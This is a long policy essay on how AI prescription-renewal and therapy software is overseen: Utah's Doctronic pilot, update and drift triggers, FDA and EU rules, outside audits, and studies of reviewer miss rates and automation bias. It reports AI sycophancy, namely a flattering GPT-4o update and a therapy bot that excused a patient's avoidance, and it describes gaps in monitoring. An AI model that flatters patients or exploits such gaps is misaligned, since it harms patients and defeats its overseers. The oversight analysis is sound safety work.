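The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April, asking it to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, and that somebody should check the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without these checks, they said, patients may stay on poor treatment for months or years. They also complained that the state had told them about the agreement only after the service went live.

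The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said the pilot already met the standard of care because medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and a physician was still approving every renewal. They added that they could change or cancel the pilot at any time if it missed its safety benchmarks.

Physician approval is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, since in phase three most patients would get their refill without a physician reassessing them. The state defends going that far on grounds of access. In its memorandum, the Office of AI Policy cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans a year die in connection with not taking their medication as prescribed, and notes that clinicians in ordinary practices often approve refills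 from a queue with little individual review. Both points are fair, but according to the three-month status report, the state still lacks robust evidence that the pilot helps, because it scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the call for suspension, while the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

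The criticism changed the pilot in ways that an agreement rate probably would not have. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards objected to some drugs on the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and left flecainide on it. In May the office proposed removing it, and has since done so. A physician who checks whether a flecainide renewal follows the protocol may never ask whether the drug should be on the list. For apixaban and two similar drugs, the office proposed a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that, and neither would be reduced however good the software's record became.

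The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed to strike the first clause and to lift the cap for renewals under the pilot. According to the state's current FAQ, companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry insurance that covers the AI's mistakes or self-insure.

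The responsibility of the physician named on the prescription is less clear. According to the FAQ, the licensing standards for these clinicians are unchanged. Yet in the Doctronic contract, the licensing division agrees not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a clinician whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. The patient could still sue, but the threat of professional discipline would be weaker. The California therapists' associations rely on that threat in their case for human care.

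### Whether a passed stage still counts after an update

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law whom Utah lists among its advisers on healthcare AI, examined the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). One of her concerns, according to TechTarget, is scope creep: once customers have accepted a tool, its supplier may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

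Doctronic has described changes of this kind. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have found many escalations overly cautious. The aim would be to approve the nine requests in every 100 that the software escalated needlessly. But the same change might also let through some of the 19 that it was right to escalate, and the physicians' 91 per cent came from a more cautious version. Matt Pavelle, the other co-founder, hopes to add new drugs, perhaps including injections for diabetes. The rule of 250 prescriptions per group gives some protection when drugs are added, but a drug that joins a group that has already passed might escape full review.

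The Utah Office of AI Policy's contract with Doctronic mentions regular updates to safety parameters and the use of patients' outcomes in training the AI, so the software is expected to change. Changes to the company's written proposal need the office's approval, but no clause defines a new model as such a change or requires a return to full review after a new model is introduced. In phase three, physicians would read 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. A bad update could then run for weeks before anyone read a case, and at least nine in ten of the renewals it affected would never be read.

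Utah's newer agreements come closer to an answer. They let software diagnose and treat a few minor conditions, such as mild acne, but at first two independent physicians must approve every prescription. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach returns the software to full human review. All of these triggers depend on a visible failure. After an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, an AI therapist might spend weeks talking patients out of taking the bus without causing a reportable event. The state's slides mention assessing drift, but only as part of a possible long-term model of regulation.

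A therapy service that wanted staged autonomy could write its own conditions for going back to full review:

- The supplier changes the foundation model, the system prompt or the threshold for flags.
- Agreement in the monthly sample falls below the rate at which the software passed.
- The service opens the software to a new group of patients, such as teenagers.
- A patient comes to serious harm after a conversation.

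If the first condition were applied strictly, every edit to a prompt would require another 250 full reviews, and a supplier might put off repairing a fault that its reviewers had found. Engineers working on refill software can avoid this by running the old requests through the new version and asking physicians to check only the decisions that changed. That works less well for therapy, because a different reply would have led the patient to send different messages. Clinicians would have to read new conversations after each change, a few dozen for a small edit and the full 250 for a new model.

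The condition would also have to cover temporary changes, such as Grow Therapy's option of switching models during an outage. Clinicians should read conversations with the substitute model as if the software were new, because the usual model's record is weak evidence of how the substitute will behave.

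## The view that outsiders must check as well

A clinic that returns to full review after every model change depends on the supplier to announce the change. If the supplier says nothing, as NEDA says Cass did with Tessa, the clinic doesn't know to return to full review. Some people therefore want a regulator or an independent auditor to check the software too, even if the clinic and the supplier read its logs carefully.

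### What the supplier and the clinic can miss

Suppliers have commercial reasons not to look for subtle faults. Williams and colleagues argue that the market rewards language models for keeping people engaged, whereas good therapy often requires friction. The patient who was excused from her bus ride thanked the software, and may have used it more as a result. A supplier would have to pay clinicians to find that fault and might lose users by fixing it. The findings could also be used in court, since the Raine family's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own flags. Some suppliers still look for such faults. Grow Therapy found and reported sycophancy in its coach, but it also decided which figures to leave out.

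The clinic can't see inside the model, and often the supplier can't either. Another company's foundation model may influence what a device refuses to answer, its content policies and its version control, according to *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the law firm Hall Render's summary of an FDA discussion paper.

Each clinic also sees only its own patients. Suppose an update produces one dangerous reply in every 5,000 conversations, and 40 clinics each hold 1,000 conversations a month. A single clinic would see one about every five months and would probably treat it as a one-off. Together, the 40 clinics would see about eight a month, enough for someone reading the pooled reports to suspect the update.

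There may currently be no pooled reports. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) quotes researchers at Binghamton University who write that when AI guidance causes harm, "no record exists outside the platform". They are describing general chatbots, whereas a clinic at least has the patient's notes and staff who know her. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over its logs, but only after someone has been hurt, and a settlement may end the case before a court examines them. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that five families settled suits in January 2026 over chatbots and teenagers' suicides or mental health crises.

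### What the FDA's advisers said about an AI therapist on prescription

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to discuss a hypothetical product, software built on a large language model. A doctor would prescribe it to an adult with major depression who had refused to see a therapist. The patient would use it alone at home.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists data drift, invented facts and bias among the risks that the committee thought important to address. The committee also wanted a way to tell when the software misses a cue that a human therapist would recognise, a concern that fits the bus conversation better. The glossary in the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) defines data drift as changes in a model's inputs only, so a supplier that monitored only data drift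 could miss an update like the one to GPT-4o.

The committee advised collecting the same kinds of evidence after release as before it, and following trends over time. For example, if the trial had tracked patients' depression scores, the supplier would keep tracking them. The committee also wanted to stop the product's function from shifting away from its intended use, and to have a plan for telling the prescriber how the patient uses it. It suggested data on engagement, adherence to treatment and symptoms.

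Symptoms are the most useful of these, because a sycophantic update could raise engagement while patients get worse. The prescriber's information would help with individual patients, but a doctor with three patients on the software couldn't tell whether an update had harmed them or each had just had a bad month. Someone would have to combine the figures from many prescribers.

The committee had discussed this wider problem a year earlier, in 2024, when it considered generative AI in medical devices generally. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported that committee members suggested periodic internal review of chat transcripts and a central database of errors. Such a database would let somebody connect the eight dangerous replies at different clinics. According to the FDA, the committee also proposed automated audits to compare each site's data with the original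 training data, and registries or non-profit bodies to pass performance results back to hospitals.

Several members in 2025 also thought that information about the foundation model on the label could help. If the label had to name the exact version, the supplier would have to revise the label at every update, which would give clinics the kind of notice NEDA says it never received.

The committee was more worried about versions of the product that involved no doctor. When the FDA asked about software sold without a prescription that would diagnose and treat depression on its own, members wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period. They were more comfortable with treatment of mild symptoms than of moderate to severe depression. The FDA does not have to follow the committee's advice.

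### Changes approved in advance

The maker of an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In its original submission, the maker can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

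For generative AI in mental health, the FDA says it would examine how specifically a plan describes the changes, what limits it sets on automatic updates, and how the maker will track performance over time. It would also examine how the maker tells users about automatic changes and whom the maker must notify if the device departs from its intended function.

In a hypothetical case, the FDA has authorised a prescription therapy product for adults with depression. The product's plan allows the supplier to adjust the safety model's threshold to reduce false alarms, as long as the model still detects at least 98 per cent of the crises in a fixed set of scripted test conversations. The supplier could use the plan to correct a fault like the one that sent Grow Therapy's clients with panic symptoms to crisis lines, but not to offer the product to 15-year-olds, treat eating disorders or sell it without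 a prescription. According to the FDA's briefing, a switch to non-prescription sale would probably need a new submission.

A new foundation model is a harder case because the supplier can't describe in advance what another company will change. The FDA might accept a plan that specifies only the tests the supplier will run, though that would stretch the idea of a planned change. Those tests might also miss problems. A plan written in the spring of 2025 would probably have left out sycophancy, as OpenAI's own launch tests did.

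### No authorised product, but one already in use

By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, checked the agency's list again on 29 September 2026 and found 1,614 entries, but still no generative AI product for a mental health condition. Moen writes for an app company, but the list is public, so anyone can repeat the check.

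The FDA has cleared other kinds of therapeutic software. Click Therapeutics' *FDA Clears Motivista (CT-155), the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Schizophrenia Symptoms* (2026) announces the clearance of a smartphone treatment for symptoms such as low motivation and social withdrawal. According to Moen, the treatment is not conversational AI.

Some American patients can nevertheless receive therapy from a generative product with the FDA's knowledge. Under a pilot called TEMPO, the agency agrees not to enforce certain rules, which can include the requirement for authorisation, while a company collects data on its device. The pilot covers only patients treated under ACCESS, a payment scheme run by Medicare's innovation centre. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, one of which is depression and anxiety.

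The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* sets the conditions for entry. The manufacturer must be based in the United States. Its device must support outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises, and must not present a potential for serious risk to patients. The FDA then asks the candidates it is considering for more information, which may include:

- evidence that the device is adequately safe and can reasonably be expected to help
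- a plan to reduce the risks and to collect, monitor and report data from everyday use
- performance goals and a statistical plan for measuring patients' outcomes
- a schedule of interim reports, for example every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress
- a date for applying for ordinary authorisation.

The FDA may also ask a participant to keep certain records. It chose the first participant, the glucose-monitor company Dexcom, in July 2026. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) warns that the agency has not evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot.

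In August 2026 Limbic, a company that builds AI for mental health care, announced that the FDA had selected it too. Its service, Unpacked, offers CBT to Medicare patients with depression or anxiety through scheduled phone calls with an AI voice agent. Limbic planned to start on 27 August. According to its press release, licensed clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts as they happen, and can change the treatment or take it over. It is unclear from the release whether they review every session in full. Talking therapy for clinically significant depression seems to carry some potential for serious risk, unless the FDA counts the clinicians' supervision as keeping that risk low.

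The pilot's six-monthly reports would be too infrequent to catch a fast change like GPT-4o's few days of flattery. TEMPO might also remove one outside check, because a manufacturer may ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and on institutional review boards, the ethics committees that normally examine a study before it starts. The FDA decides this for each device.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

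The European Union's AI Act places duties on the supplier, which it calls the provider, and on the clinic, which it calls the deployer. The main duties apply to high-risk systems. An automated therapist counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, and software intended to treat a mental disorder usually meets that condition. The main duties would generally not apply to a wellness chatbot that makes no medical claims, although its supplier must still make clear to users that they are talking to a machine.

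| | Supplier | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the software so that people can understand its limits, notice odd behaviour, override it and stop it | Give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Logs | Build in automatic recording of events, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
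| Monitoring after release | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the product's life, following a written plan | Watch how the software works in use, following the supplier's instructions |
| Suspected danger | Correct, disable or withdraw the product, and inform the authorities | Suspend use, and inform the supplier and the authorities |

These rules do not require a clinician to approve each reply, so a human on the loop could satisfy them. But the clinic must name that person and give them enough authority to act. A clinical director could use this requirement to argue for protected hours and the right to switch the software off.

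The duty to keep logs is weaker than it looks, because an "event" need not include the words of the conversation. A supplier could record times, versions and errors, and the director still couldn't see what the software told a patient. Six months of logs is also a short record for anyone looking for gradual change.

The Act treats updates much as the American system does. A supplier needs a new assessment for a substantial modification, but not for changes that it planned and had assessed at the start. Since August 2025, foundation model companies have also had to give the businesses that build on their models up-to-date documentation of what the models can and cannot do.

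The duties in the table have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists individually, such as the triage of emergency patients. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, including medical devices, and so to most automated therapists. Until then, suppliers of medical devices must still follow Europe's medical device rules, which also require monitoring and incident reports.

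### What Utah asks of chatbot suppliers

Utah's House Bill 452, in force since May 2025, applies to suppliers of mental health chatbots. It covers generative software that holds conversations like those between a patient and a therapist, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition.

The supplier must make the chatbot disclose that it is AI before the first use, when a user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. With some exceptions, the supplier may not sell or share a user's identifiable health information or messages. It must label advertisements in the chat and may not target them using what the user writes. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation.

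The law uses an incentive, rather than a duty, to get suppliers to check the quality of the therapy. A supplier that writes a safety policy, files it with the state and follows it gains a defence against certain claims that its chatbot has practised without a licence. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in developing and reviewing the chatbot, and how the supplier tests it before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. It must also describe how users can report harm, how the chatbot responds to an acute danger, and how the supplier puts users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit. To qualify for the defence, the supplier must also keep a record of the foundation models it used.

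This gives suppliers a financial reason to look for faults, and the state can compare the filed policy with what a company actually did. But the regular reviews may be internal audits, so a supplier can qualify for the defence without letting any outsider read a conversation.

### Alignment plausibility

Williams and colleagues want regulators to examine how a company made its software and how it supervises it, in addition to the results. They call their proposed standard alignment plausibility. The name comes from biological plausibility, the argument that a new treatment or test works through a known mechanism in the body. A supplier would have to support three claims about its product:

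- It has written down the values the software should follow, in enough clinical detail to guide a reply. The published principles of today's general models don't tell a model to withhold reassurance that would reinforce avoidance, which is the instruction that the bus conversation needed.
- It has trained the model to follow those values and has measured whether the training worked. A second language model often judges the replies during training, and if the same commercial incentives shaped the judge, the system is partly marking its own work.
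- It watches the software after release much as a clinical supervisor watches a therapist. It looks for drift and for harms that build up across sessions, and revises the values or the training when it finds a fault.

The regulator would judge the three together for a specific product, use and group of patients, so a good record for the underlying model would not be enough.

The proposal borrows from the safety case, which NHS England's standards also use. A developer can argue that its system cannot cause harm, that outside controls prevent harm, or that people can trust the system even where it could cause harm. Williams and colleagues reject the first argument for therapy, because any model that converses freely can produce a harmful reply. They consider controls insufficient, because a filter that checks single messages misses harm that develops slowly. They therefore rely on trust, which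 they admit is the hardest to demonstrate. Methods for measuring a model's values are far less mature than the physiology behind biological plausibility, and they hope that an ambitious standard would lead developers to improve these methods.

The proposal would usefully make the supplier commit in writing to a view of good therapy, which clinicians could then dispute. But a plausible mechanism is weak evidence on its own, as many drugs with convincing biology have failed in trials. Williams and colleagues also ask for evidence from before and after release. They would leave the choice of measures largely to the developer, though regulators might set minimum expectations. Such minimums seem essential given the commercial pressures that Williams and colleagues describe.

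A supplier that rents its model would also struggle with the second claim, since only the foundation model company knows how it trained the model. The third claim idealises clinical supervision, which Williams and colleagues call universally applied even though many American therapists stop receiving it once they qualify. They also write that even a well-trained model "will still drift during deployment". The study they cite compared the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT, so it is better evidence that updates change a model than that a model drifts without them.

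### Repairs that can't wait for approval

Critics of device regulation fear that it would delay fixes. OpenAI began to repair GPT-4o on a Sunday night. If it had needed a regulator's approval first, people would have gone on confiding in the flattering version for weeks or months. Rules written for products that rarely change could also tie a therapy product to a foundation model that its maker is about to retire.

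The FDA seems to accept part of this objection. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is exploring alternatives to methods designed for software with fixed outputs, because nobody can test every input such a device might receive. The agency would assess the software more the way a medical school assesses a doctor, starting with standard tests of knowledge, communication and safety, then moving to evidence from real or realistic patients.

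The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the monitoring methods it suggests: periodic repeats of the standard tests, clinicians' review of samples, and checks for declining performance. She notes that under current quality rules a design change triggers new checks after release, but generative AI may get worse without a design change. She adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, and that in her experience the FDA has been reluctant to accept such trade-offs.

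Patients would bear the extra uncertainty, so the exchange is fair to them only if the monitoring happens. They are also poorly placed to protect themselves. The patient who stayed off the bus, for example, had no reason to think the advice was bad. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the paper's suggestion that software for patients may need stricter controls than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise an error.

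The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency set 19 October 2026 as the deadline for comments.

A regulator could avoid most of the delay by treating repairs and extensions differently. A supplier could restore an earlier authorised version at once and report it within a day or two, but would need approval before widening what the software may do or whom it may treat. New safety limits may be urgent, but an oversensitive one can frighten patients with panic disorder, so somebody should review them soon after they go live.

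### What an outside checker would need to see

The more serious objection is that outside bodies can't judge conversations they can't read. MedTech Dive quotes the lawyer Kayla Cristales, who thinks the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates", which would leave those companies to decide what the regulator learns.

The FDA's discussion paper offers a partial answer for foundation models. Their developers could file information about a model directly with the agency, in what it calls a master file, without becoming responsible for each device built on the model. The agency could then learn things that the supplier doesn't know. In Europe, authorities will be able to demand a supplier's logs if they give reasons.

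Privacy is a difficulty because patients did not write their messages for a regulator to read. A supplier could remove identifying details before an auditor reads the transcripts, as the hospital in the Boston study did for Google, or have the auditor read them on its premises. An auditor with a test account could also hold scripted conversations with each new version, which would require no patient data. But these conversations won't reveal that the patients have changed, or that the software has spent a month discouraging one of them from doing her homework.

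A useful outside check would therefore need at least the following:

- A dated list of every change to the foundation model, system prompt, retrieved documents and thresholds, including temporary switches during an outage.
- A test account on the version that patients are actually using.
- A random sample of whole conversations from all clinics, with the same patients' earlier conversations and, where possible, their treatment plans. The checker has to draw the sample, because a supplier that picks the conversations can leave out the bad ones.
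- The raw safety scores, the flags, and what people did about each flag.
- Symptom scores, complaints, dropouts and serious harms, broken down by software version and by clinic.

The checker also needs a way to have a bad version withdrawn. A clinic can stop using the software with its own patients, but only the supplier, or a regulator with power over the supplier, can protect patients at the other 39 clinics on the same day.

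## Do clinicians catch the errors in front of them?

Whether a clinic reads every conversation or an auditor draws a perfect sample, someone still has to recognise the bad replies. Critics of full review, including Grow Therapy, doubt that readers reliably notice rare errors. Supporters can answer that review by a tired reader is still better than no review.

No published experiment seems to have counted what clinicians miss when they read therapy logs for weeks. The evidence comes from studies of people searching for rare signals and of doctors checking other kinds of software output.

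### Rare events and tired readers

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* bases its claim about attention on the work of Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. Mackworth had servicemen watch a pointer on a blank dial for two hours. The pointer moved one step every second, but about twelve times each half hour it jumped two, and the men had to press a key when they saw this. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

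The company's paper concludes that even highly motivated people struggle to attend to rare events for more than 30 minutes. That is fair, but Mackworth's men still caught more than 70 per cent of the double steps at the end of two hours. They also had only a moment to see each one, whereas a log stays on the screen until the reader closes it. Reading conversations takes more thought than watching a dial, though reading a hundred polite chats about sleep in a day may be nearly as monotonous.

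People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they aren't tired. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues at Harvard had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. When tools were rare, they learned to give up sooner. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that most of these extra misses disappeared if people could take back a hasty answer, so some may have been slips of the finger.

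Experts doing their normal work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known cancers to a hospital's ordinary screening workload, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30 per cent of these cancers, compared with about 12 per cent when they read the same cases in a test set where half were positive.

Bad replies from an automated therapist may be even rarer, since Therabot's staff corrected only about one in 2,000. But a cancer can be hard to see on a mammogram because it is only a faint shadow, while the reply about the bus was in plain English and the difficulty was in recognising that a kind sentence was a mistake.

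### Doctors who check a language model's writing

A simulation published in 2025 comes closer to reading logs. Twenty primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages using drafts by a language model, and the researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and that on average they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors as having serious implications for safety.

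This result is more likely due to quick reading of fluent, polite text than to the rarity of errors, since more than a fifth of the drafts contained one. An automated therapist's replies are fluent and polite too. The doctors were also trying to answer patients while checking the drafts, so a reviewer whose only job is to find bad replies might do better. Four errors are too few to support a general miss rate.

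Clinicians seem to be less trusting in everyday practice. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the software's draft in 58 per cent of cases, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only about a quarter of all replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Heavy editing doesn't prove that they caught the errors, since a clinician may change the tone and leave a wrong fact in place.

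The most encouraging figures come from medical notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. However, a reviewer of therapy logs was not in the conversation, so she can't rely on memory as a clinician checking her own dictation can. *For the record* also says that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. In the bus conversation, for example, the software never encouraged the patient to make the journey.

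### When the software has already given its opinion

At a service like Grow Therapy's, a reviewer may see a flag or a score beside the conversation. If the automated evaluator has rated a bad conversation "Good", she may accept that rating without checking it enough, an error called automation bias.

The largest effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

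| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The opening run of correct suggestions resembles the months when a clinic's screening software performs well and the reviewers learn to trust it.

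A randomised trial in Pakistan tested how errors in a language model's advice affect doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe the design in their protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. One group was offered unaltered recommendations, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three cases. Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the reasoning at an average of 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with the faulty set. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

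That average probably understates the harm from faulty advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may be larger still. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none.

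Explaining a model's predictions may not help clinicians catch its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which predictions from a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent. When the predictions came with explanations, accuracy was 63.9 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement. A written justification for an automated evaluator's score therefore does not necessarily make the score easier to overrule.

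Human advice can also produce this bias. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whether they believed it came from software or a radiologist. A colleague's note of "fine" could mislead a second reviewer in the same way.

All these participants were diagnosing patients, and their cases had agreed answers. A therapy reviewer judges conduct, where the right answer is often open to dispute. That could make her more willing to defer to a score or more confident in her own opinion, but the trials don't show which.

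### Whether clinicians agree on what an error is

A miss rate makes sense only if people agree on what the reader should have found. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two clinicians read the same 100 conversations and each picked ten at random to call poor, their ratings would still match on 82 conversations on average.

| | Second clinician: poor | Second clinician: acceptable |
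|---|---|---|
| First clinician: poor | 4 | 6 |
| First clinician: acceptable | 6 | 84 |

The two reviewers agree on 88 conversations, but much of that agreement could arise by chance. If each passed 90 per cent of conversations at random, they would both pass 81 per cent and both fail 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent.

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

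A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Real ratings show similar gaps between percentage agreement and kappa. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), human annotators and a language model agreed on whether a counsellor's replies were harmful in 78 to 87 per cent of dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

In the invented example, whichever clinician the clinical director treats as correct, the other has missed six of the ten poor conversations. Both may have been careful. Until the clinic decides what counts as a poor conversation, it can't tell a missed error from a difference of opinion.

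In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found little agreement among three certified psychiatrists who rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages. The psychiatrists scored each reply on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session in which they practised together and discussed their disagreements. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.087 for how well the reply stated the software's limits to 0.295 for active listening, all below the 0.424 that raters of CBT sessions achieved.

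Much of the disagreement came from consistent differences between raters. One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of replies a 2 for stating limits, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. More practice might not have made their scores agree, because they wanted different things from the software.

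The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about replies concerning ADHD, though by only 0.14 of a point. Their disagreement about replies that risked encouraging avoidance, the fault in the bus conversation, was between the two.

The replies in the study came from general models and mostly scored well, so the narrow range of scores probably lowered the correlations, as it did for the trainees' CBT sessions. The paper also describes its harm scales inconsistently. It defines 5 as the best score on every scale, but later describes one psychiatrist's high harm scores as a sign that this person saw more harm. If the definition is right, this psychiatrist was the most lenient about harm, despite being the strictest about limits.

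Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Six licensed clinicians at Spring Health, the company that developed the rating scheme, rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians independently rating each one. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. The team checked agreement and gave the raters feedback after every 30 conversations, and the running figure fell only from 0.81 to 0.77.

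The two studies' results probably differ so much because the clinicians were asked different questions. Bentley and colleagues gave theirs a form with 30 specific items they could check against the transcript, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts when one was needed. The psychiatrists in the other study rated qualities such as empathy on a scale. The raters, chatbots and statistics also differed, so the comparison can't prove that the form was responsible.

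Even with specific items, the clinicians sometimes disagreed seriously. All three gave the same answer on 75 per cent of the ratings, but when two of them differed, the most common pairing was "Best Practice" against "High Potential for Harm". An alpha of 0.77 may also be hard to reproduce in ordinary logs, because chance-corrected statistics fall when one answer is much more common than the others. Two clinicians who agree on 88 conversations in 100 have a kappa of 0.76 if each rates half of them poor, but 0.33 if each rates only ten poor.

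Experts may agree least about sycophancy. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from language models. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on how far it offered another way to see the problem, and 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user. The last figure is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.04 to 0.64. Reviewers would need to judge how far replies endorse the user to notice an update like the one to GPT-4o.

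A clinic could reduce the problem by asking narrower questions. Clinicians who are asked "Was this reply appropriate?" can each apply their own school of therapy. A better question is "Did the reply give the patient permission to skip a task in her treatment plan?", because two people can check the answer if they have the plan. The clinical director would have to choose the questions, and some good therapists would disagree with her choice.

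### Ways to make reviewers better

Short sessions have some experimental support. Mackworth found that men who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance. A clinician with 40 patients and 17 hours of logs a week would need 34 half-hour sessions, or about seven each working day. That is possible if she sees patients in between. But errors would be just as rare in shorter sessions, so much of Wolfe's effect would remain.

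Planting errors is the best way to measure how well reviewers catch them. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, and the mammogram study did it with known cancers. A clinic could invent conversations containing errors that several clinicians have agreed on, then mix them with real logs. The director should tell reviewers that planted cases exist, and must remove them before anyone tries to call the invented patients. Some errors should be as subtle as the one in the bus reply, because otherwise a reviewer who catches only obvious errors would score too high.

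Measuring one reviewer's miss rate takes many planted errors. A reviewer who misses 6 out of 20 has an observed miss rate of 30 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 per cent. With 100 planted errors, the uncertainty falls to about nine points either way. Most clinics would have to pool their reviewers' results, which would measure the service but show little about individuals. Planted errors might also improve detection by making faults less rare. Wolfe's group found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses in a later visual search, but nobody seems to have tested this on conversations.

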